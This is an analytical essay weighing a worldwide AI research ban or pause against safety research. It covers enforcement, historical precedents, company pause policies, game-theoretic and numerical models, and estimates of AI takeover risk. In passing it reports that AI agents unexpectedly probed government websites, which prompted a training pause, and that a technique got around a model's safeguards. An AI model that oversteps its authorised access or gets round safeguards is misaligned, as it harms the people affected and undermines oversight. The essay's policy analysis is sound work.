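Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are rough guesses, made in 2025, of the time needed to reach the present frontier. Getting from there to superintelligence could take much longer.

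A six-month delay might let defenders repair a batch of security flaws before attackers can find them. It would do little for a research program that needs ten years, and the United States would give up its lead to get it. A ban in one country makes sense mainly as a first step towards an international agreement, so its supporters need a plan in case other governments refuse.

### The objection from surveillance

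Even if a halt could work, it might require a dangerous amount of government power. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has argued that a world government strong enough to enforce a ban would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who works at MIRI) thinks an indefinite pause would eventually fail without something like a worldwide police state. But he has also suggested that gradually tightening ordinary regulation might hold AI research back for around 50 years. He therefore objects mainly to a permanent ban, and MIRI's proposed halt might end within those 50 years.

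How much surveillance a halt requires depends on algorithmic progress. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, inspectors have to watch groups of chips a third as large each year to get the same assurance. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below a single chip within three years, and governments would then be inspecting homes and small offices. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible. Belrose's fear therefore becomes realistic if the ban on research fails, but while the ban holds, officials need to watch only data centers and some thousands of specialists.

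Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could have unrivaled power. This reply is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon but weak for someone who thinks it is decades away, since that person would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

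Past restrictions are some evidence that a halt could be enforced. Tightening regulation helped to stop nearly all construction of new nuclear power plants in the United States for decades, without a police state. But that was easier than enforcing a worldwide halt on AI would be, because anyone can see a nuclear plant and it did not matter much if another country built one.

### Whether a ban that people can evade would still work

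Supporters also reply that an imperfect ban could be useful. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. They guess that making it illegal to publish new ones would deter 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Most researchers want to publish and do work that others respect, and investors avoid projects that could put them in prison.

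The 99.9 percent compliance figure is invented, but if 0.1 percent of the 70,000 people who attend AI conferences ignored the law, 70 would continue their work. Without large data centers, they could do little to scale known techniques. They might be enough to find a new method that needs little computing power, if one exists. The law would also not deter a government's secret program, since that government would be responsible for enforcing it. A ban that people could evade would therefore probably delay strong general AI, perhaps by years, but nobody could rely on it to prevent a determined attempt.

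### What earlier bans achieved

Precedents can show that governments are willing to accept a kind of rule, but Scher and colleagues note that such precedents do not show that the rule would work for AI.

Nuclear arms control is the most encouraging example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities with the help of some 1,400 cameras, so continuous monitoring of data centers would have a precedent. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Keeping the number of nuclear states that low is an achievement, but if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI thinks, a halt could not allow even one failure. Nuclear inspectors also have a physical material to look for, whereas people can copy an algorithm in seconds.

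The convention banning biological weapons took effect in 1975 without any system of inspection, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly ran a huge weapons program for years. A ban on AI research could be violated in the same way, because AI research resembles biology more than uranium enrichment. It can take place in small laboratories, and most of it has peaceful uses. Governments have sometimes left activities out of a treaty because they were hard to detect, as the test ban treaty of 1963 did with underground nuclear tests. Negotiators on AI would be tempted to leave out small-scale research for the same reason, and the treaty would then not cover the third case.

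Human cloning is an example of restraint with very little policing. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person since, even though the United States has no federal law against it. When a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison. Professional disapproval can evidently restrain researchers much as a law would. But hardly anyone stood to profit from cloning people, while AI companies expect enormous profits from strong general AI.

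US export controls on encryption had mixed results. Until 1996 the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. Companies obeyed, and many sold weaker products overseas, but Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP appeared in 1991 and soon spread abroad anyway. A similar rule on AI algorithms might well slow large companies without keeping the algorithms secret.

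The newest case also concerns cryptography. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency made this request in early December 2026, after the two companies' models had found cryptographic weaknesses. Anything further was to go to a small team in contact with the agency. In their December 5 reply, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

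The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), objects to slowing the research. She favors careful disclosure and argues that nobody can count on discoveries staying in one country or a few laboratories. That is a strong argument against restricting any research in one country alone, but it applies less well to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Defenders who stop looking for weaknesses in a code are worse off because the weaknesses exist anyway, whereas a superintelligence would not exist until somebody built it.

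### The US order against Claude Fable

Some people who want a halt see the events of June 2026 as evidence that governments can impose one. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomes the precedent, but he thinks the government handled it "like a clown show".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that an export control order of June 12 barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find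 too.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in return to look for security weaknesses itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

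Shapira is right that AI companies are not beyond the US government's reach. The government used powers it already had to take a leading model away from all its users within hours. But the order restricted the use of finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. It also affected only one company, which obeyed at once and did not try to hide anything. A worldwide halt would have to work against governments that refuse to comply and try to hide what they are doing.

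### What Trump and Xi agreed

Any agreement like MIRI's depends on the United States and China, and so far their leaders have agreed on very little. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed without specifying them, and that China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

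US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something more definite, a commitment to always involve people in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) points out that no written statement from the talks includes it. Even if both sides keep this promise, it would only restrict the use of AI in war. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training or offered to let the other count its chips.

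The incident channel is still a step toward a halt. Scher and colleagues list hotlines between the two governments among the first measures to take, and they expect a full agreement to grow out of smaller ones, as arms control did. The United States and the Soviet Union, however, began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969 and did not accept inspectors at each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty. If a dialogue that began in 2026 took the same 18 years, it would lead to inspections in 2044.

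## Policies between a total ban and safety research alone

A worldwide halt could take many years to negotiate, but governments and companies can adopt other restrictions sooner. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, offers a useful way to compare them. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay, which argues that safe development depends on three abilities:

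- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or slow development when safety requires it.

Someone who supports safety research alone hopes that safety progress will keep up with AI capabilities without any restraint on development. A total ban relies on restraint and needs little risk evaluation, because it forbids development whatever the risk. The policies in between use risk evaluation to decide when development should stop and when it can continue, so they fail if the evaluation is poor.

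### A temporary pause

The simplest pause has a fixed length. In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did.

Even a fixed pause that everyone obeyed might achieve little. Companies could use the time to buy more chips and prepare their next large training run, which takes months anyway. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, better hardware and higher spending multiply the available computation by 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75, each year. After a one-year pause, the next training run could be almost four times as large as the last, and developers would have skipped the intermediate systems they might have learned from. A government can reduce this jump, known as an overhang, by also limiting chip purchases or by lifting the pause in stages.

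A pause is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study the most capable systems that are still safe. But someone has to recognize that moment and be far enough ahead of rivals to stop. Carlsmith calls using up that advantage on safety work "burning a lead". A company six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind.

A pause can instead last until a condition is met. Lawmakers then have to choose a condition strict enough to matter but possible to meet eventually. Carlsmith doubts that a single pause would solve the problem for good, and prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability.

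*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes slowing AI progress rather than stopping it. Governments would restrict the computation that companies use for AI research, adjust the restriction as conditions change, and tax the use of more capable systems. This would avoid a sudden jump in progress at the end of a pause. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use inside each company, which is harder than checking whether a large training run is under way.

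### Conditional permission

Marcus borrowed a version of conditional permission from Anthony Aguirre, under which a developer must give an independent authority high assurance of safety before building systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy.

Aguirre worries most about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot can be general but depend on a person to direct it. Aguirre hopes that "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties, could provide many of the same benefits. Carlsmith expects people to lose more than Aguirre hopes by giving up the full combination. Tools can also be easy to convert into systems with all three properties. An engineer can make a chatbot more autonomous by adding agent software, for example, so the authority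 would have to consider what users could build from a system.

A company submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. The regulator approves or rejects the case without building anything, so no single body has to control all the AI. Countries already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants this way. Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to demand at least as much detail in an AI safety case as regulators demand for nuclear power or commercial flight.

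The difficulty is that "high assurance" requires an extremely reliable review. Suppose that one proposed system in ten is dangerous, and that the review approves 90 percent of the safe ones and, by mistake, 20 percent of the dangerous ones. The share of approved systems that are dangerous is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 2.4\%$$

To get this share down to 0.1 percent, the authority would have to reject all but about one in 120 dangerous systems. Nobody has shown that evaluations of leading models are that reliable. An honest authority might therefore approve nothing for years, which would make conditional permission a ban in practice. A less careful authority, or one that relied on the companies for its expertise, might approve almost everything.

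Carlsmith sees another problem if the regulator is international. A US company can show its methods to a US regulator and expect them to stay secret. If the regulator also had Chinese staff, the US government would assume that those methods would soon reach China, where a secret project could use them. The review would then speed up the projects it was supposed to prevent. Conditional permission is therefore much easier to run within one country than worldwide.

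### Restraint by companies

Companies can also promise to stop, through "responsible scaling policies" (RSPs). *RSPs are pauses done right*, an earlier defense of these policies, points out that the promises take effect only when a model has abilities that could cause harm. It also argues that once most companies have committed to safety standards, governments can easily force the reckless minority to follow them.

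OpenAI's version is its *Preparedness Framework*. In the 2025 text, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the framework's promise that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The promise is voluntary, though the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have some policy of this kind. AINews highlights another clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

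In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply these rules. After the Hugging Face incident, it also found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computation as the work it monitored.

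Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's decision and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes.

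OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11. That day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. On September 20, OpenAI stopped work again, this time on both training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites in* linked the decision to agents' unexpected behavior toward government websites. Work resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company now trains leading models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

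These pauses show that voluntary restraint is possible despite competition. But they lasted less than a month in total, and although OpenAI still had one of the best models in November, it might not have after a year's pause. The second pause came only weeks after the first, so the August improvements had not been enough. OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as a trigger and when the evidence was good enough to resume, while it was rewriting the framework that contained its promises.

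OpenAI has since tried to make such decisions more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any leading reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to answer it. The heads of research and safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a serious alarm in time.

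A veto is valuable because a single worried executive can use it. But everyone who holds one works for OpenAI, so the procedure lacks the independent authority Aguirre wants.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so. The usual defense of such a decision is that a careful company that pauses alone may only let careless ones take the lead. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but it also supports rules that apply to all companies.

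OpenAI now asks for such rules. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss in predicting text, so, like loss, it is weak evidence of general ability.

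| Policy | What triggers it | Who decides | What ends it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | A date, or a warning such as a dangerous test result | Governments, or companies together | A date or a condition | Nobody uses the time well; an overhang builds up; the condition is too lax or impossible |
| Speed limit on research | Evidence that AI is advancing faster than people can adapt | Governments | Gradual relaxation | Companies disguise research as ordinary use |
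| Conditional permission | A plan to build a more capable system | An independent authority | Approval, for that system only | The authority misses dangers, or can approve nothing |
| Restraint by a company | The company's own tests or an incident | Its executives | Their judgment that safeguards are adequate | Rivals catch up; the company rewrites its rules |

### Whether a rival would hold back too

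Carlsmith uses an example of two countries to challenge the common assumption that a rival will race whatever one does. Each country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

To find the best choice, the country can assign extinction a value of 0, a world it leads 1, and a world its rival leads *v*. Suppose that a shared world is halfway between the last two, and that a country that rushes alone finishes first. If the rival holds back, the two choices are worth

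$$\text{rush: } 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{hold back: } 0.9 \times \frac{1+v}{2}$$

If the rival holds back, holding back is better whenever *v* is more than 1/9. But if the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4*v*, so the country should rush too. Each country does best by copying the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Two governments in this position need to reassure each other that they have stopped, but each would rather stop if the other does.

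The result depends on both governments believing in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that a government will rush regardless if it sees little risk of extinction. A government may also fail to detect that its rival is rushing. The example is a reason to try negotiation and inspection rather than assume they will fail, though they still might.

### What a delay costs

If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters, people who might have lived will die during any delay. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the interests of people now alive justify a delay of a few years at most. On this argument, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than the other danger people face in that year. Even if the danger from AI starts at 99 percent, how long to delay depends mainly on how fast that danger falls.

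Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and puts humanity's yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. If superintelligence would eliminate both, delaying it for a year of safety research that reduces the risk from AI by one percentage point is worthwhile both for the survival of people now alive and for humanity's future. A reduction of 0.3 points makes the delay worthwhile only for humanity's future, and a reduction of 0.05 points is too small to make it worthwhile for either.

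Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, which makes delay harder to justify. Carlsmith thinks that figure is too high, and he gives more weight to future generations. For both reasons, he expects a delay of a few years, perhaps more, to be worthwhile. His conclusion is reasonable if researchers make the easiest discoveries early. The assumption that superintelligence would end nearly all death is very optimistic, and delay is even easier to justify without it.

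The same comparison is an argument against demanding proof of perfect safety before a pause can end. Once the risk is falling only slowly, further delay may cost more than it saves. Algorithmic progress also makes a pause harder to maintain. If it halves the computation needed every eight months, as in an estimate that Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computation could match a paused leader in

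$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27 \text{ months}$$

Carlsmith considers a pause of a few years much more realistic than one of several decades. He also warns that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian governments, and that a worldwide system for approving AI could concentrate power because no neutral body exists to run it.

### Arguments that safety research does harm

Some critics think safety research does more harm than good because it speeds up AI. For example, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human ratings as a way to make AI do what people want, and companies then used it to make chatbots that millions of people would pay for. But on average, safety research probably speeds up AI only a little. If ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on safety, and an hour of safety work advances capability as much as an hour of capability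 work, safety research speeds up progress by 10 percent. The objection is strong against projects that make AI much more useful but only slightly safer.

Safety research can also make a dangerous race look responsible. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement also accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web. The Center does safety research itself, so its complaint is about a company's conduct, not safety research in general.

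In the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt argues that imperfect safety work encourages people to build ever more powerful AI in the belief that someone will find a solution in time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who also doubts that people can control superintelligence, replied that research might raise the chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent.

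A simple formula can test both views. Let *q* be the chance that someone builds superintelligence and *s* the chance that it is safe. The chance of disaster is

$$q\,(1-s)$$

If research raises *s* from 1 to 2 percent, the second factor falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. The research then does net harm if the reassurance it gives raises *q* from 50 to 51 percent. But if research raises *s* from 50 to 75 percent, *q* would have to double to cancel the benefit. Hunt's objection is therefore convincing only to people who expect safety research to achieve almost nothing.

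### A climb to Armageddon

The most original version of the objection is about timing. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. Chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so a friend should refuse. The same reasoning applies to AI if four premises are true:

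1. A safety failure is certain to happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

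Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a philosophical puzzle whose conclusion most readers will find implausible. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

The certainty of failure depends on how fast safety improves. If the yearly chance of failure stays at 10 percent, failure is certain eventually. If the chance is 10 percent in the first year and then halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is

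$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots) \approx 19\%$$

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly for long. Safety measures depend on fallible people, and each step toward perfection is harder than the last, while a powerful system can do great damage without being precise. These are good reasons for doubt if AI's power keeps growing forever. But a government can refuse to allow the next increase, which is better than withholding safety research and waiting for an accident.

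The second premise fails for measures that limit damage as well as prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, since the climber can also grab them as she falls. OpenAI's central system for stopping its models is more like the handles than the chalk, because it can reduce damage after something has gone wrong.

The argument's deeper flaw is that it judges safety only by the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Likewise, preventing a small AI disaster does no harm if the larger one would have happened anyway.

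Cappelen and colleagues answer that an early disaster might make people more cautious and so prevent the larger one. The events of 2026 give this answer little support, since OpenAI launched Astra within two months of disclosing the Hugging Face incident. But that incident killed nobody, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people might change much more. Even so, allowing such a disaster to happen as a warning would be a terrible gamble, because governments can restrict AI without one.

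The argument still helps in choosing which research to support. A method that only makes AI reliable enough to sell more widely deserves less support from people who fear a later catastrophe.

### Where safety research and a ban help each other

A pause is worth having only if it ends well, which takes research. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to increase human intelligence, so that smarter researchers could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of increasing intelligence to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a halt is likely to last. He would rather use the time for alignment research, much of it done by AI.

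Enforcement also requires technical work. Inspectors would want chips that reveal their location and ways to verify what a company trained without learning its secrets. These tools don't make any AI system safer, but safety engineers could develop them. A ban may never come, however. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but disagrees with people who would abandon alignment research for it, because that research could be decisive with or without a ban.

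Restraint can in turn encourage safety research. *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* argues that companies would invest more in alignment if they faced a delay until their systems were safe. It adds that most people can't contribute to technical research but could campaign for postponement, so the two efforts need not compete much for workers. They still compete for donors' money and for the few people who understand both subjects.

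| Activity | Helps safety if there is no ban | Helps a ban or pause |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes: they show when to stop and when to resume |
| Containment and monitoring of AI agents | Yes | Yes: people keep using existing models |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes: they expose violations |
| Alignment research | Yes | Only if the ban or pause is meant to end |
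| Tracking chips and verifying training | A little | Yes |
| Campaigning for a treaty | No, unless it also leads to weaker rules | Yes |

A ban and safety research conflict most directly over automated alignment research. This research needs capable models, a lot of computation and freedom for AI to propose its own experiments, and a strict ban would restrict all three. A government that wants both policies has to write an exception for this research and check that companies don't use the exception to build more capable AI.

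## A worked decision with numbers, and the evidence that should change it

The choice between safety research and a ban depends on how likely each of the four cases is, how much safety research transfers, and whether governments could enforce a ban. A small calculation can combine judgments about all three. Its numbers are illustrative guesses that readers can replace with their own, and it is useful mainly for finding out which disagreements affect the choice.

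### The model

For each case, take the probability *p* that the case is true, the chance *c* of a catastrophe in that case without the policy, and the share *s* of that danger that the policy would remove. The benefit of the policy is the sum over the four cases:

$$\text{risk removed} = p_1c_1s_1 + p_2c_2s_2 + p_3c_3s_3 + p_4c_4s_4$$

A catastrophe here means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

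| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Share removed by safety research | Share removed by an enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known techniques suffice | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 2. They suffice once a component is added | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. A different method that needs little computation | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 4. Out of reach for decades | 0% | None to remove | None to remove |

Research removes less in the second and third cases because less of today's work transfers. The ban removes little in the third case because inspectors can't find projects that run on a few chips. The ban's shares also have to be multiplied by *e*, the chance that governments adopt the ban and make it hold. If adoption has a 20 percent chance and half of such bans would hold, *e* is 0.1.

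### A believer and a skeptic

A believer in known techniques gives the four cases probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.15. For this person the two policies remove

$$\text{research: } 0.10 \times (0.50 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.10 \times 0.10) = 0.021$$

$$\text{ban: } 0.10 \times (0.50 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.20) \times e = 0.0695\,e$$

The total danger is 8.5 percentage points. Research removes 2.1 of them, and a ban that was certain to hold would remove 6.95. Research and a ban reduce the danger equally when *e* is 2.1/6.95, or about 0.30.

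A skeptic gives the cases probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The total danger is then 6.0 points, of which research removes 1.0 and a ban certain to hold would remove 3.3. The ban again matches research if its chance of holding is about 0.30.

Doubt about feasibility therefore roughly halves the value of both policies without changing which is better. The believer and the skeptic should both prefer research if they put *e* at 0.1, and the ban if they put it at 0.5. Disagreement about scaling laws doesn't affect that choice, but a modest disagreement about inspections could reverse it.

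The two break-evens are so close partly by luck. The break-even would be 0.33 for someone certain of the first case, 0.22 for the second and 0.50 for the third, so any mixture falls between 0.22 and 0.50. A person who shares Byrnes's expectations might give the cases 0.05, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.20, which puts the break-even at 0.41. They have more reason than the others to prefer research, provided some of it transfers to the new method.

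Neither policy removes any danger in the fourth case, so its probability affects how much each policy is worth but not the break-even. *Broad Timelines* notes that many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. If the skeptic cut the fourth case from 0.40 to 0.20 and raised the others in proportion, both policies would be worth a third more.

### When doubt does favor a ban

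If safety research helps only in the first case, it is worth 1.5 points to the believer and 0.3 to the skeptic, while the ban is worth as much as before. The break-even falls to about 0.22 for the believer and 0.09 for the skeptic.

This is the best version of the argument that doubt about known techniques leaves a ban as the only option. It needs two premises, that known techniques will probably fail and that research on them will be useless for whatever replaces them. The second is hard to defend for research on containment, monitoring and most tests of behavior. Even if both hold, a ban with a 9 percent chance of success reduces the danger by only 0.3 points on the skeptic's estimates. A ban could be better than research and still not be worth doing.

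### Whether the assumed numbers are reasonable

The 10 percent chance of catastrophe lies between the median and mean answers in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Those estimates allow for the possibility that advanced AI never arrives, so the same researchers might give a higher figure for the first three cases.

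Other estimates are far higher. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses an example in which AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the chance of takeover at 7 to 75 percent, depending on how hard governments and companies try to prevent it.

The choice between the policies doesn't depend on which estimate of the chance of catastrophe is right, as long as the chance is the same in the first three cases. Raising it to 75 percent makes every benefit in the model 7.5 times as large and leaves the break-evens unchanged. The break-evens do change if one case is more dangerous than the others. Someone who fears a sudden leap might put the chance of catastrophe in the third case at 50 percent, which would raise the skeptic's break-even from 0.30 to 0.39.

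The share that research removes is the least certain input. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a comparison. Li Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts. In each month the danger is

$$(\text{danger of running the current model} + \text{danger of training a stronger one}) \times \exp(-S)$$

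where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's main example, moving chips from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. In a milder example it falls from 25 to 14 percent. Research thus removes 32 percent of the danger in one and 44 percent in the other, somewhat more than the 30 percent assumed here for the first case. Customers give up about two months' worth of AI services.

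That support is weaker than it looks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes the main risk figures from the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as an example. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research to match the Project's guess that strict regulation could cut the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

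The 90 percent figure for the ban depends on how long the ban lasts. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. If a ban only postponed the same reckless race, the figure would be close to zero.

### What the policies cost

So far the model treats both policies as free. To add costs, someone can ask how many points of danger they would accept to avoid paying for a policy. Suppose the answer is 0.1 point for research and 1 point for a ban, because a ban also requires inspections, restrictions on researchers and the loss of useful products. The ban is then better than research when

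$$e > \frac{\text{research benefit} + 1 - 0.1}{\text{benefit of a ban that is certain to hold}}$$

which is 0.43 for the believer and 0.58 for the skeptic. Doubt about feasibility now matters, because the skeptic pays the same price for a smaller benefit. A skeptic can therefore oppose a ban consistently, but the reason is its cost, not the mere fact that nobody has built the technology.

As Bostrom argues, delay also harms people now alive. At the death rate Carlsmith uses, deaths during the delay would cancel a ban's whole 6.95-point benefit to them after about nine years, even if the ban were certain to hold. This estimate probably overstates the harm, because it assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived at once and ended nearly all death, and it leaves out everyone born later.

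Sarma and colleagues discuss a common argument for preparing early, which is that preparing too little seems worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared in the 2020s will still have testers, monitoring systems and trained staff, which are useful anyway.

They also give the case against putting too much weight on short timelines. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source developers and cripple defensive AI tools. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and delayed, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged. Taken to extremes, the argument for acting on short timelines can justify almost any precaution, since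 each one might prevent a disaster.

Both points are sound, but they apply to different policies. The case for preparing early is convincing for testing and monitoring, because they remain useful even if the forecast is wrong. It is much weaker for a research ban, which would have little lasting benefit if strong general AI was never close.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes only catastrophes from strong general AI, so it leaves out any hacking or accidents by present systems that safety research would prevent. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem as autonomous agents spread through the economy. The value of AI to a country would then depend on how much benefit is left after accidents and misuse. If research prevents lesser harms worth 0.4 points in every case, and a ban on superintelligence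 prevents none of them, the break-even rises for both people.

A ban can also backfire if only one country obeys it and the timing is bad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the leader alone obeys a monthly limit on risk, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI rises from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the rival catches up and two dangerous programs run side by side. In the same model, the chance of a catastrophe from either country's AI is only 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months, about the longest it can wait without losing its lead.

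The table shows the value of *e* above which a ban is better than research. Each row after the first makes one change to the original model. In the last row, a failed ban raises the total danger by a fifth, about the same proportion as in Gan's example.

| Version of the model | Believer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Research is useless outside the first case | 0.22 | 0.09 |
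| A ban costs 1 point and research 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
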